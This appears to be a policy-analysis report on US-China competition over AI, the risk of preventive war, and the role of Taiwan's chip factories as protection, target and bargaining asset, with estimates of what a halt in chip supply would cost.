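### Protect, threaten or reassure

Mueller identifies three approaches to averting a preventive attack. One is for a state to protect its AI by defending, hiding or duplicating the important parts, so that an attacker expects to fail. However, the state pays most of the cost beforehand, and an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed. Mueller also includes strikes on the attacker's weapons in this approach, though these could start the war the state wanted to avoid.

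Threatening retaliation may cost less, because the United States already maintains large forces to deter China. But a government that announces exactly what would trigger retaliation shows its rival how far it can safely go, and may later be committed to a response it no longer wants.

Reassurance gives the rival more reason not to attack. The United States might offer it by sharing some of the benefits of AI or being more open about its plans. Mueller compares a China facing decisive defeat in the AI race to Japan in 1941, whose government entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He doubts that promises alone would persuade Beijing at present. Benefits work better if they continue for as long as both sides keep to an agreement, because each side then has something to lose by breaking it.

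The approaches can conflict. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also make it better at attacking, and weapons meant for retaliation may look like preparations for a first strike. Mueller therefore favours measures that do little to undermine the other approaches, such as backup systems and better ways of identifying attackers. He also advises a government leading the race not to exaggerate the military power of AGI. But companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate it, and Washington has little control over what they say.

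### Should data centres be easy or hard to attack?

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND in April 2026, sets out a strategy focused on protection. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. They draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want the United States to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

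Mazarr also puts resilience first but would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which works only if data centres remain vulnerable. Delaney writes that someone who wanted MAIM to succeed might support policies such as remote data centres and cybersecurity below the highest level. Someone who preferred that the United States race would strengthen the data centres and threaten saboteurs with severe retaliation.

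Protection seems the better choice if AI advances gradually, because it reduces the temptation to attack and helps against criminals and terrorists. Protection is less reassuring if one country could soon dominate the other. If China expected American data centres to be beyond its reach in two years, it would have a reason to attack them now, which is the commitment problem again. Frelinger and Mueller's second element, defences against new AI-enabled weapons, could help if both countries had them, because China would have less to fear from an American lead that it could survive.

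### The three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would bring three dangers at once: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or the winner might lose control of its AI. They point out that Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from a position of strength assumes that the United States could build superintelligence without China launching a preventive war.

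Efforts to reduce the first danger can increase the other two. A government determined not to lose may cut back on safety testing, keep its work secret and let automated systems make more military decisions. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Predd and colleagues found that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend action against China's AI progress.

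Slowing down would make an American defeat more likely if China did not slow down too. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear to be racing, and they see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

They also recommend sharing research on keeping AI under control, a step that doesn't depend on China's intentions. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. Research on AI control might be harder to share safely, since a method that makes a model more obedient could also make it more useful to an army.

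## What leaders in Washington, Beijing and Taipei believe about AI

A leader who expects AI to bring slow and widely shared gains has little reason to attack a data centre or blockade Taiwan over it. In the bargaining model, a declining government acts on its own estimate of how much weaker it will become, whether or not that estimate is correct.

Unless it expects very heavy losses from war, a government might attack because of a forecast that it thinks is probably wrong. Suppose, with the model's earlier values of d = 0.9 and p1 = 0.5, that Chinese leaders see some chance that American AI will cut their later odds of winning to 10 per cent, and otherwise expect the odds to stay even. If their losses from war would equal 0.2 of the stake, attacking becomes the better choice once they put that chance above 26 per cent. With losses of 0.3 the threshold is 44 per cent, and with losses of 0.4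 they never attack.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralise all its opponents. According to the extinction doctrine, people will lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without overturning the balance of power. A government that believed in dominance would want to stop its rival's AI project and continue its own. One that feared extinction would want to stop every project, including its own, and one that expected replacement would have no urgent need to act.

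### Beijing puts adoption first, but AGI is rising

Chinese officials have set clearer goals for using AI than for reaching AGI. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI Plus plan in August 2025. Its main numerical targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach penetration rates of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that the latest five-year plan also favours "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving cars. These plans fit Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI.

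Beijing could believe in AGI and still emphasise adoption because it cannot buy enough compute. Brookings points out that Chinese companies compete on efficiency and practical uses partly because they lack the chips and money to match American data centres.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that the Communist Party wants both wide use of AI, which brings it growth and legitimacy now, and frontier research, which might bring AGI under Chinese control later. He traces the AGI ambition to a 2017 national plan that included general AI models and to a 2018 Politburo session at which Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI. Beijing's city government backed an AGI institute in 2020, and other local governments followed. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity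 and win the advantage".

Some of Johnson's evidence is weaker than his title suggests. The Chinese phrase he translates as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI. He cites a contest in Anhui province that drew more than 300 teams as evidence, but it rewarded applications, and a province could hold such a contest without expecting machines to match people at everything. He also treats a remark by the head of Alibaba, that AGI is a certainty, as a sign of what the Party thinks, though the remark may have been meant to impress investors.

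The evidence about Chinese researchers is stronger. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* reviews scientific publications and finds that many credible Chinese scholars take AGI seriously and work under a mandate to gain a "first mover advantage". CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes local projects that expose AI to real-world problems to make it more general. Under this approach, a factory robot serves both AI adoption and the pursuit of AGI, so an outsider could not tell from the factory which goal Beijing valued more.

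To judge how far China is pursuing AGI, CNAS considers four interpretations of what is happening there. It concludes that a messy, still-developing mix of all four describes the country best. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI developers as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

This seems the fairest reading of the record, but it doesn't show what Xi expects AGI to do. He could want it badly and still doubt that the first country to build it would dominate the others. AI Plus has milestones as late as 2035, which fits a government preparing for a long contest better than one expecting the contest to be settled suddenly in 2027.

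AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* calls China an "aggressive fast follower". If American companies stopped releasing models that China could copy, Beijing would have to decide whether it could still accept being second. Its view of AGI might then change much faster than its published plans do.

### Washington talks about winning

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to Rendall and colleagues. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs under military control, whereas private companies still run American work on AGI, with far more money than most government programmes have. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026.

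Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in American policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. In Transformer's account, these ideas led the Biden administration to try to slow China by restricting its access to chips. But the first sweeping export controls date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so fear of AGI explains the later tightening better than it explains the first controls.

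The Trump administration still describes AI as a race. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In its July 2025 action plan, the White House said that whichever country achieved dominance in AI would gain overwhelming economic and military advantages, according to *The Myth of the AI Race*, a January 2026 essay. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

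A president could use these slogans about a very profitable industry, so they do not show that Trump expects a decisive strategic advantage. His officials now call AI in general "superintelligence", or SI. When he told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States led the world in superintelligence, he meant AI in general, not machines far cleverer than people. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also called the technology "almost completely good" and promised to oppose any global regulation of it.

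The 2026 calls to slow AI development rest on the same comparison with China. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. By Sacks's figure, that would allow a slowdown of six to nine months at most. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to leave time for caution.

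A larger lead might make Washington more willing to slow down, but Beijing would see only that the gap was growing and would have to trust that the Americans meant to use their lead for safety. Qian doubts that any lead would be enough for Washington to slow down. She argues that anxiety about losing to China makes Americans seize on evidence that supports their fear, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. Trump has so far resisted new guardrails, saying he wants to preserve American leadership.

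### Taipei plans for industry and defence

Taiwan's government has treated AI as an industry to build and a tool for its armed forces. In his May 2024 inaugural address, President Lai Ching-te promised to turn Taiwan from a silicon island into an "AI island". In November 2025 he proposed about $40 billion in additional defence spending, part of it for air defence and for command systems that use AI. Neither plan depends on AGI arriving by a particular date.

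In June 2025 Taipei added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese firms need a licence to sell them sensitive technology. This is consistent with wanting to keep China's military and chip industry behind, regardless of what Taipei believes about superintelligence.

Taiwan's safety may depend more on what others believe about AI than on what its own leaders believe. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo warns that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island in ways it otherwise would not consider. President Lai can reassure Beijing about his own intentions, but he cannot control how fast Anthropic or OpenAI appears to be moving.

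### A year of summits

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May they discussed AI and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In Washington in September they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a separate line of communication for AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which match almost word for word except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the State Council wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the American term. Neither announcement, as quoted there, defines an incident, so each side would have to decide for itself whether a runaway model or suspected sabotage called for a message.

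On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but had "no illusions" about their differences. Chinese experts have given similar reasons for talking. A publication of CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a growing recognition on both sides that some AI risks are too large for any country to handle alone.

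The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made by AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". This would go well beyond their earlier promise about nuclear weapons. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Such a pledge is also hard to check, because an inspector could not tell by looking at a drone how autonomously its software would operate in a war.

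The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that a fourth meeting was expected in Miami in December, at the Group of 20 summit. This diplomacy is useful but reveals little about what either leader expects from AI. A hotline takes little to set up, and a government would want one whether it feared a decisive shift, a runaway model or an ordinary misunderstanding.

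### What the chip decisions suggest

Decisions about chips are a better test because they require giving something up. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, Beijing limited imports of it to give priority to China's own chip industry, Brookings reports. China thus accepted less computing power now in return for more independence later. A government that expected the contest to be over in two years should have bought every advanced chip it could get. Beijing may also distrust American hardware or expect Washington to cut off supplies again, but those are also the motives of a government planning many years ahead.

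US policy is just as hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will soon shift power decisively. An administration that believed every month counted would not let China buy H200s. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump also put off tougher limits before the Shenzhen summit, explaining, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." He suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

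Other American decisions point the opposite way. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips. American officials seem to hold different beliefs about AI, and Trump has weighed those beliefs against the soybean trade and courtesy at summits.

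On this evidence, both governments are acting as if AI is a very important technology in a long rivalry, and neither is acting as if it expects a decisive shift within a year or two. This is somewhat reassuring about the present, but a new model or an alarming intelligence report could change a leader's mind within weeks, whatever his earlier chip policy.

Observers also cannot tell from a government's conduct why it has held back. In *China's AI Strategy*, Rinehart (2025) recounts a question from Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University to a panel in Washington. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and listened to the American laboratories, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable", and he asked why it had not been more destabilising. Xi may not believe the laboratories, he may believe them but expect to catch up, or he may have no response worth the risk. In the first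 case, better AI could frighten him into acting, but in the last, he might stay cautious even if he were already frightened.

### Does talk of a race create one?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the supposed race between two superpowers for a decisive advantage is largely a story, but that acting on it could make it true. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he finds it plausible that AI could one day let a leader turn its position "into a lasting global advantage". However, he disputes the claim that China is already racing to achieve this.

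Triolo calls the AI arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy and fears how it feeds itself. American officials who think China is racing restrict its access to chips and urge their own companies to hurry. Chinese officials see an attempt to hold their country down, so they put more money into domestic chips and frontier models, which the Americans then take as proof that they were right. Triolo thinks the belief that the other side is ahead may matter more than who really is. He also recalls that Amodei warned in 2017 that an American-Chinese race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025, Triolo counted Amodei among the strongest advocates of winning such a race.

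The timing supports only part of this argument. Johnson's examples from 2017 to 2020 came before the American chip controls and before most politicians had heard of AGI, so American talk did not create China's interest in general AI, though it may well have made that interest more urgent. Beijing's preference for domestic chips over the H200 is what one would expect from a government that had learned not to rely on American supplies.

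People who believe the United States and China are in a contest over AI understand that contest differently. Anthropic describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States has tightened export controls and kept its advantage in compute, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, the United States has left loopholes open and Chinese companies have caught up. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to treat its advice with care. But it also says the first world offers a better chance of working with China on safety.

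Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, accept that the United States and China are rivals in AI but see at least five races between them rather than a single sprint to AGI. These include races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to spread it through the economy and to shape the technology that other countries use. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* goes further, describing a contest in which several countries can win and leads on benchmarks "flip monthly". Leads do change that often among the top companies, but Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones since 2023.

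The United States and China would still be rivals if nobody called their rivalry a "race", since China would still claim Taiwan and both countries would still want the best chips and weapons. But the word implies a finish line, and officials who believe there is one have to treat any delay as a possible defeat. If they saw several separate contests instead, they could lose one and make up for it in another.

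## Taiwan's chip factories as protection, target and bargaining asset

The United States and China both need advanced chips to pursue their AI goals, and Taiwan, which Beijing claims, makes most of the best ones. Some analysts think the factories protect Taiwan because losing them would seriously harm any great power. Others think the factories make an attack more likely because American AI depends on them far more than Chinese AI does.

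### How much comes from Taiwan

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that Taiwan has 62 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which do a computer's calculations, and 31 per cent for less advanced ones. Other estimates are higher. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, factories on the island make about 90 per cent of the advanced logic chips that AI requires. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at more than 90 per cent, though TSMC now makes some of its chips in Arizona. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, puts Taiwan's share of capacity for the most complex logic chips at 92 per cent, but its source is a 2023 working paper.

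The estimates probably differ mainly in how narrowly they define an advanced chip. Bloomberg's figure is the better guide to losses in the phone, computer and car industries. The higher figures are more relevant to AI because TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's most powerful processors.

### What factories elsewhere could replace

TSMC's plant in Arizona began making 4-nanometre chips in 2025, including some for Nvidia. (A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area.) *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, a Lawfare analysis by Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), explains that these chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished device. TSMC has promised more than $100 billion for further American factories, packaging and research, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States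 is unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 per cent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. The Stimson Center notes that Taiwan has called moving 40 per cent of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible".

South Korea's Samsung can make chips at 5 nanometres and below, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe TSMC as the only company that makes them at the scale and precision frontier AI requires. Moving a design from TSMC to Samsung can take a year or more, because engineers have to adapt it to each manufacturer's process. TSMC's first Japanese plant makes older types of chip, and Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese company, plans to start making 2-nanometre chips in 2027.

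A war would also damage the countries that might replace Taiwan's chip production. Bloomberg Economics estimates it would cut South Korea's GDP by 23 per cent and Japan's by 14.7 per cent in the first year, partly by disrupting their ports. Replacement factories would therefore be more useful if the disruption were confined to Taiwan than if fighting spread across the region.

### What China makes for itself

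Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from its AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Chinese factories can barely keep up with demand.

Huawei's output is still less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's by Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026, which are 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. One H100-equivalent is the computing power that an Nvidia H100 processor has on paper. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

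For now, the tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Part of China's supposedly domestic chip supply has also come from Taiwan. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained TSMC-made processors and South Korean memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also gives a median estimate that Nvidia chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. That is about a third of all the AI compute in the country, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A halt in Taiwan's chip production would therefore hurt China's AI industry too, though less than America's.

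### The two parts of the silicon shield

The silicon shield is the claim that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. On this view, China holds back because its own economy needs the chips, and the United States and its allies would defend Taiwan because their economies need them too.

There is good evidence that China needs Taiwan's chips. American export controls target the most powerful AI processors and the equipment to make them, but China's factories still put Taiwanese chips into many phones, computers and machines. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supply as America's.

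However, China would be partly protected from a chip shortage because it makes 32 per cent of the world's older types of chip and could stop exporting them. In the war that Bloomberg Economics models, Chinese industry is left about 30 per cent short of chips. Outside China, production falls by 75 per cent in advanced electronics and by 65 per cent in other industries that use chips. Taiwan's chip factories have also failed to prevent pressure short of war. Bloomberg's index of tension in the Taiwan Strait, based on Chinese military activity and official rhetoric, has risen markedly since President Lai took office in 2024.

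America's need for Taiwan's chips, the other part of the shield, is a better reason to expect American help against a blockade than against an invasion. A war to save the factories would probably stop them working, whoever won. An American president who cared only about chips would therefore have a strong reason to deter an attack but a weaker reason to fight once missiles had hit the power stations. A blockade would leave the factories standing, so breaking it would bring the chips back.

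Chips are also only one of the reasons the United States cares about Taiwan. It signed a defence treaty with the island in 1954, decades before TSMC existed. Taiwan is part of the chain of islands from Japan to the Philippines that limits the Chinese navy's access to the Pacific, and this position would matter even if all chips were made in the United States.

Taiwan can use its chip factories to bargain with Washington, but doing so reduces its leverage. Each plant that TSMC builds in America earns goodwill but also makes the United States slightly less dependent on the island. Moving production also hurts Taiwan's economy, because semiconductors account for about a fifth of its GDP, according to DW. Taipei has an interest in moving enough production to satisfy Washington while remaining indispensable, but it cannot be sure that any amount will do both.

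### How export controls could make the factories a target

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American policy is weakening the protection Taiwan gets from its chip factories. When China can buy Taiwan's best chips, it stands to lose them by attacking. Export controls already deny China many of those chips, so it has less to lose, while American companies' AI plans depend on the same factories. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, they might see an attack on Taiwan as a way both to achieve unification and to deprive the Americans of chips.

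The argument also gives Beijing a reason to hurry, because cutting off Taiwan will do less to slow American AI once factories in Arizona can work without the island. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see the time left before then coinciding with several political dates. Xi has ordered the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, the Communist Party holds a congress late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States have presidential elections in 2028.

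They don't predict an attack. They expect politics to remain Beijing's main consideration and list reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about the PLA. He may also think talk of AGI is overblown.

The exposure figures suggest a further objection: export controls have reduced China's stake in one category of chip, but an attack would interrupt supplies of every category. To accept that, Beijing would have to care more about its relative position in AI than about much of its manufacturing industry. It also has ways to hurt American technology companies that would harm China less. In 2025 it answered American controls with restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, which The Cairo Review expected to interrupt production at makers of electric vehicles. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick caution that this leverage may diminish over time.

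Beijing, as well as Washington, is reducing China's stake in Taiwan's chip factories. A January 2026 US rule allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, up to a total that IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates at about one million. An H200 has about the same rated computing power as an H100, so a million would provide more computing power than Huawei's whole output for the year. According to Forkast, Washington approved sales to ten large Chinese companies in May, but the deals then stalled because Beijing had not cleared them. Each Taiwanese-made chip that China declines leaves it with less to lose in a war. Whatever Beijing's motive, this weakens the factories' protection of Taiwan as much as a US refusal to sell would.

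### Why capturing the factories would not capture their output

An advanced chip factory depends on companies in many countries. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and its engineers and spare parts keep them running. Other suppliers provide ultra-pure chemicals, measuring equipment and software. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre with sources up to 2023, say the most advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them.

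Taiwanese staff could quietly ruin the factories even if the buildings survived. Sabotaged photomasks, the patterned plates that determine what gets printed on each chip, would be harder for an invader to detect than a demolished building. Yadav and Reason consider such sabotage more credible than a threat to blow up the factories in advance. Demolition would wreck Taiwan's economy, give Beijing material for propaganda, and remove one of America's reasons for coming to the island's aid.

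They are less confident that China would stay cut off. They doubt that governments could sustain sanctions against an occupied Taiwan for long, since the sanctions would hurt everyone, and they think an evacuation of key engineers is unlikely. So China might get some of the factories working again over many years with the remaining staff, and Huawei already has chip designs that have been manufactured on TSMC's equipment. But this would help China little in a race that analysts expect to last only a few years. The main attraction of taking the factories during such a race would be to deprive the United States of them.

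### Quarantine, blockade, invasion and destruction

How long supply would stop depends on what China did.

| Action | Condition of the factories | Chips leaving Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Intact, with possible delays to fuel and chemicals | Reduced, depending on which cargoes Beijing lets through |
| Blockade | Intact, but short of electricity and materials | Few or none while it lasts |
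| Invasion | Probably damaged, without reliable power or staff | None during the fighting, few for years afterwards |
| Destruction | Lost | None until other countries build replacements |

A quarantine would let China say it was only enforcing customs rules. Finished chips are light and valuable and usually travel by air, so inspections of ships alone might hardly affect chip exports at first. The inspections would affect the factories through their imports, because Taiwan's fuel arrives by sea.

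In a full blockade, electricity would probably be the main constraint. In the CSIS war game where no ships got through, Taiwan had run out of coal by the ninth week. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a blockade would stop the island's chip exports, cutting world production of smartphones and similar devices by 60 per cent and of cars and home electronics by 30 per cent. Even if the blockade ended with the factories undamaged, chip exports would not recover immediately, because an advanced chip takes around three months to make.

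An invasion would also cause physical damage. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial areas, so even accurate missiles might hit factories. Bloomberg Economics also expects cyberattacks or cut undersea cables to interrupt the utilities the factories rely on, and engineers may refuse to work under bombardment. Replacing destroyed factories would take years.

### Chips in place and chips still to come

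If Taiwan's chip supply halted, data centres in Virginia or Texas could keep running existing AI systems on the chips they had, apart from those that failed. Companies could also go on training models and improving their algorithms, but their computing capacity would stop growing.

Suppose a country has 100 units of AI compute and would have had 225 a year later, the growth rate AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected for the world in 2025. If new supply stops completely, the country still has 100 units after a year, or 44 per cent of what it would have had. After two years it has 20 per cent.

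The loss from a year's halt in production depends on how fast the stock of AI computing power was growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts recent growth at 2.6-fold in a year, so a halt would leave the stock at 38 per cent of the size it would otherwise have reached. It also finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, and by that measure the figure would be 22 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that supply-chain bottlenecks will slow annual growth to 1.25-fold by 2031, when a year's halt would leave 80 per cent.

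Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The table counts these shares as 72 units and 10, and assumes that both stocks would normally grow 2.25-fold. Huawei's output in 2026 equals a little over two-fifths of China's compute at the end of 2025, as implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, so the table assumes that Chinese factories can add 4 units a year. If they ran short of foreign memory and materials, they might add only 1.

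| Case, after one year | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 162 | 22.5 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Neither country gets new chips | 72 | 10 | 7.2 to 1 |
| US gets none, China adds 4 | 72 | 14 | 5.1 to 1 |
| US gets none, China adds 1 | 72 | 11 | 6.5 to 1 |
| US gets a quarter of its usual supply, China adds 4 | 94.5 | 14 | 6.8 to 1 |
| US gets a quarter of its usual supply, China adds 1 | 94.5 | 11 | 8.6 to 1 |

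The halt narrows the gap only if China's stock grows by a larger percentage than America's. If China adds 4 units, the United States has to lose more than about two-thirds of its expected new supply for the gap to narrow. In the last case the gap widens, because Chinese factories lose output too and America has other sources. Arizona's output therefore matters long before it could meet American demand, provided its chips no longer need packaging in Taiwan.

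China would also need a long halt to catch up. If its production doubled every year from 4 units and the United States got no new chips, China would draw level in a little over four years. By then new American factories should be running. Washington could also concentrate the chips it had on fewer projects, as the president does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

A smaller loss could still matter in a close race. If half of AI progress comes from additional compute and half from better algorithms, and the algorithms keep improving at the same pace, a year without new chips would set the United States back about six months. Its average lead over China is seven months. China would almost catch up only if its own progress did not slow, which is doubtful because it would lose smuggled chips and foreign parts. The calculation also fails if an intelligence explosion comes mainly from better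 software. The United States might then complete it on the chips it already had, which would be several times as many as China had.

### What it would cost both economies

AI companies would bear only a small part of the cost of a war. Bloomberg Economics estimates that the world would lose about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 per cent of GDP. China's economy would shrink by 11 per cent and America's by 6.6 per cent. Bloomberg assumes a 40 per cent loss for Taiwan, based on other modern wars.

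These estimates combine the chip shortage with an end to US-China trade, blocked shipping and a financial shock. They assume that neither country strikes the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. Bloomberg Economics warns that the American loss could be larger, because its model leaves out interruptions to the supply of Chinese minerals and because American share prices and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI. If every industry that uses chips shut down, the global loss would exceed 15 per cent.

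An older estimate is worse for both the United States and China. In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, commissioned a confidential report on the loss of Taiwan's chips. It projected that output would fall by 11 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in China, according to Ground News' *Secret Report Warned Taiwan Chip Loss Would Rival Great Depression*. The association's members were then seeking subsidies for American factories, which gave them a reason to emphasise the danger.

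In both estimates, China loses about one and a half times as large a share of its economy as the United States does. In AI, the United States would lose more, because most of the lost chips would have been American. A Chinese leader concerned mainly with the economy should therefore want Taiwan's factories to keep working, but one concerned mainly with a race to superintelligence might not.

RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which participants from the US government and chip-using industries generally found no good short-term responses to a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply. RAND concludes that the countries best able to withstand a loss of Taiwan's output would have the advantage. Chip stockpiles would help countries do this, as would factories outside Taiwan. Stockpiles can be ready sooner, but AI chips become outdated so quickly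 that a large reserve would be expensive to maintain.

### Would Beijing go to war over chips?

China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry. Its forces shelled islands held by Taiwan's government in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. Xi presents unification as central to China's national revival and to the Party's legitimacy. Bloomberg Economics considers the most likely trigger for war to be a belief in Beijing that Taiwan is about to declare independence or otherwise make its separation permanent.

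If these motives dominate, the shield is weaker than its supporters hope. Yadav and Reason think that even a threat to destroy the factories would do little to deter an invasion, because Beijing values Taiwan for other reasons. The same reasoning weakens the case that chips will cause a war. A leader who would not give up Taiwan to save the chip industry is also unlikely to risk a failed invasion, and perhaps his own rule, just to slow American AI companies.

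Chips could affect when Beijing acted more than whether it did, and they don't clearly favour an early attack. An attack would hurt the United States most before its new factories are ready, which gives China a reason to move before 2030. But China's own chipmakers are growing, so each year of waiting reduces what China would lose. Beijing would have a strong reason to put hurting the United States ahead of limiting its own losses only if it expected AI to settle the rivalry within a few years.

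## How an AI lead could enter a crisis over Taiwan

China was pressuring Taiwan long before AI mattered to either side, and it would continue to if AI progress stopped. A lead in AI would therefore enter a dispute with its own causes and timetable. It could do so in five ways. Beijing might attack early because it expected an American lead to close off its options, or restrict Taiwan's trade to slow American AI. Washington might use a lead to make Beijing back down. Beijing might use its own AI to tighten its hold on Taiwan without a war. The two governments might also bargain over Taiwan as part of a wider deal on AI.

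### The strait in late 2026

At the end of 2025, Chinese forces practised closing Taiwan's main sea and air routes in a two-day exercise, Justice Mission 2025. Rocket artillery fired into waters within 24 nautical miles of the island, and the drill disrupted hundreds of civilian flights, according to Military Times' *Chinese drill near Taiwan seen as test run for blockade* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Beijing halved its air missions near Taiwan and sent out more coastguard patrols, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*. Chinese military activity in the western Pacific then rose sharply in October and November. *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Yang, 2026) attributes the rise to several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise.

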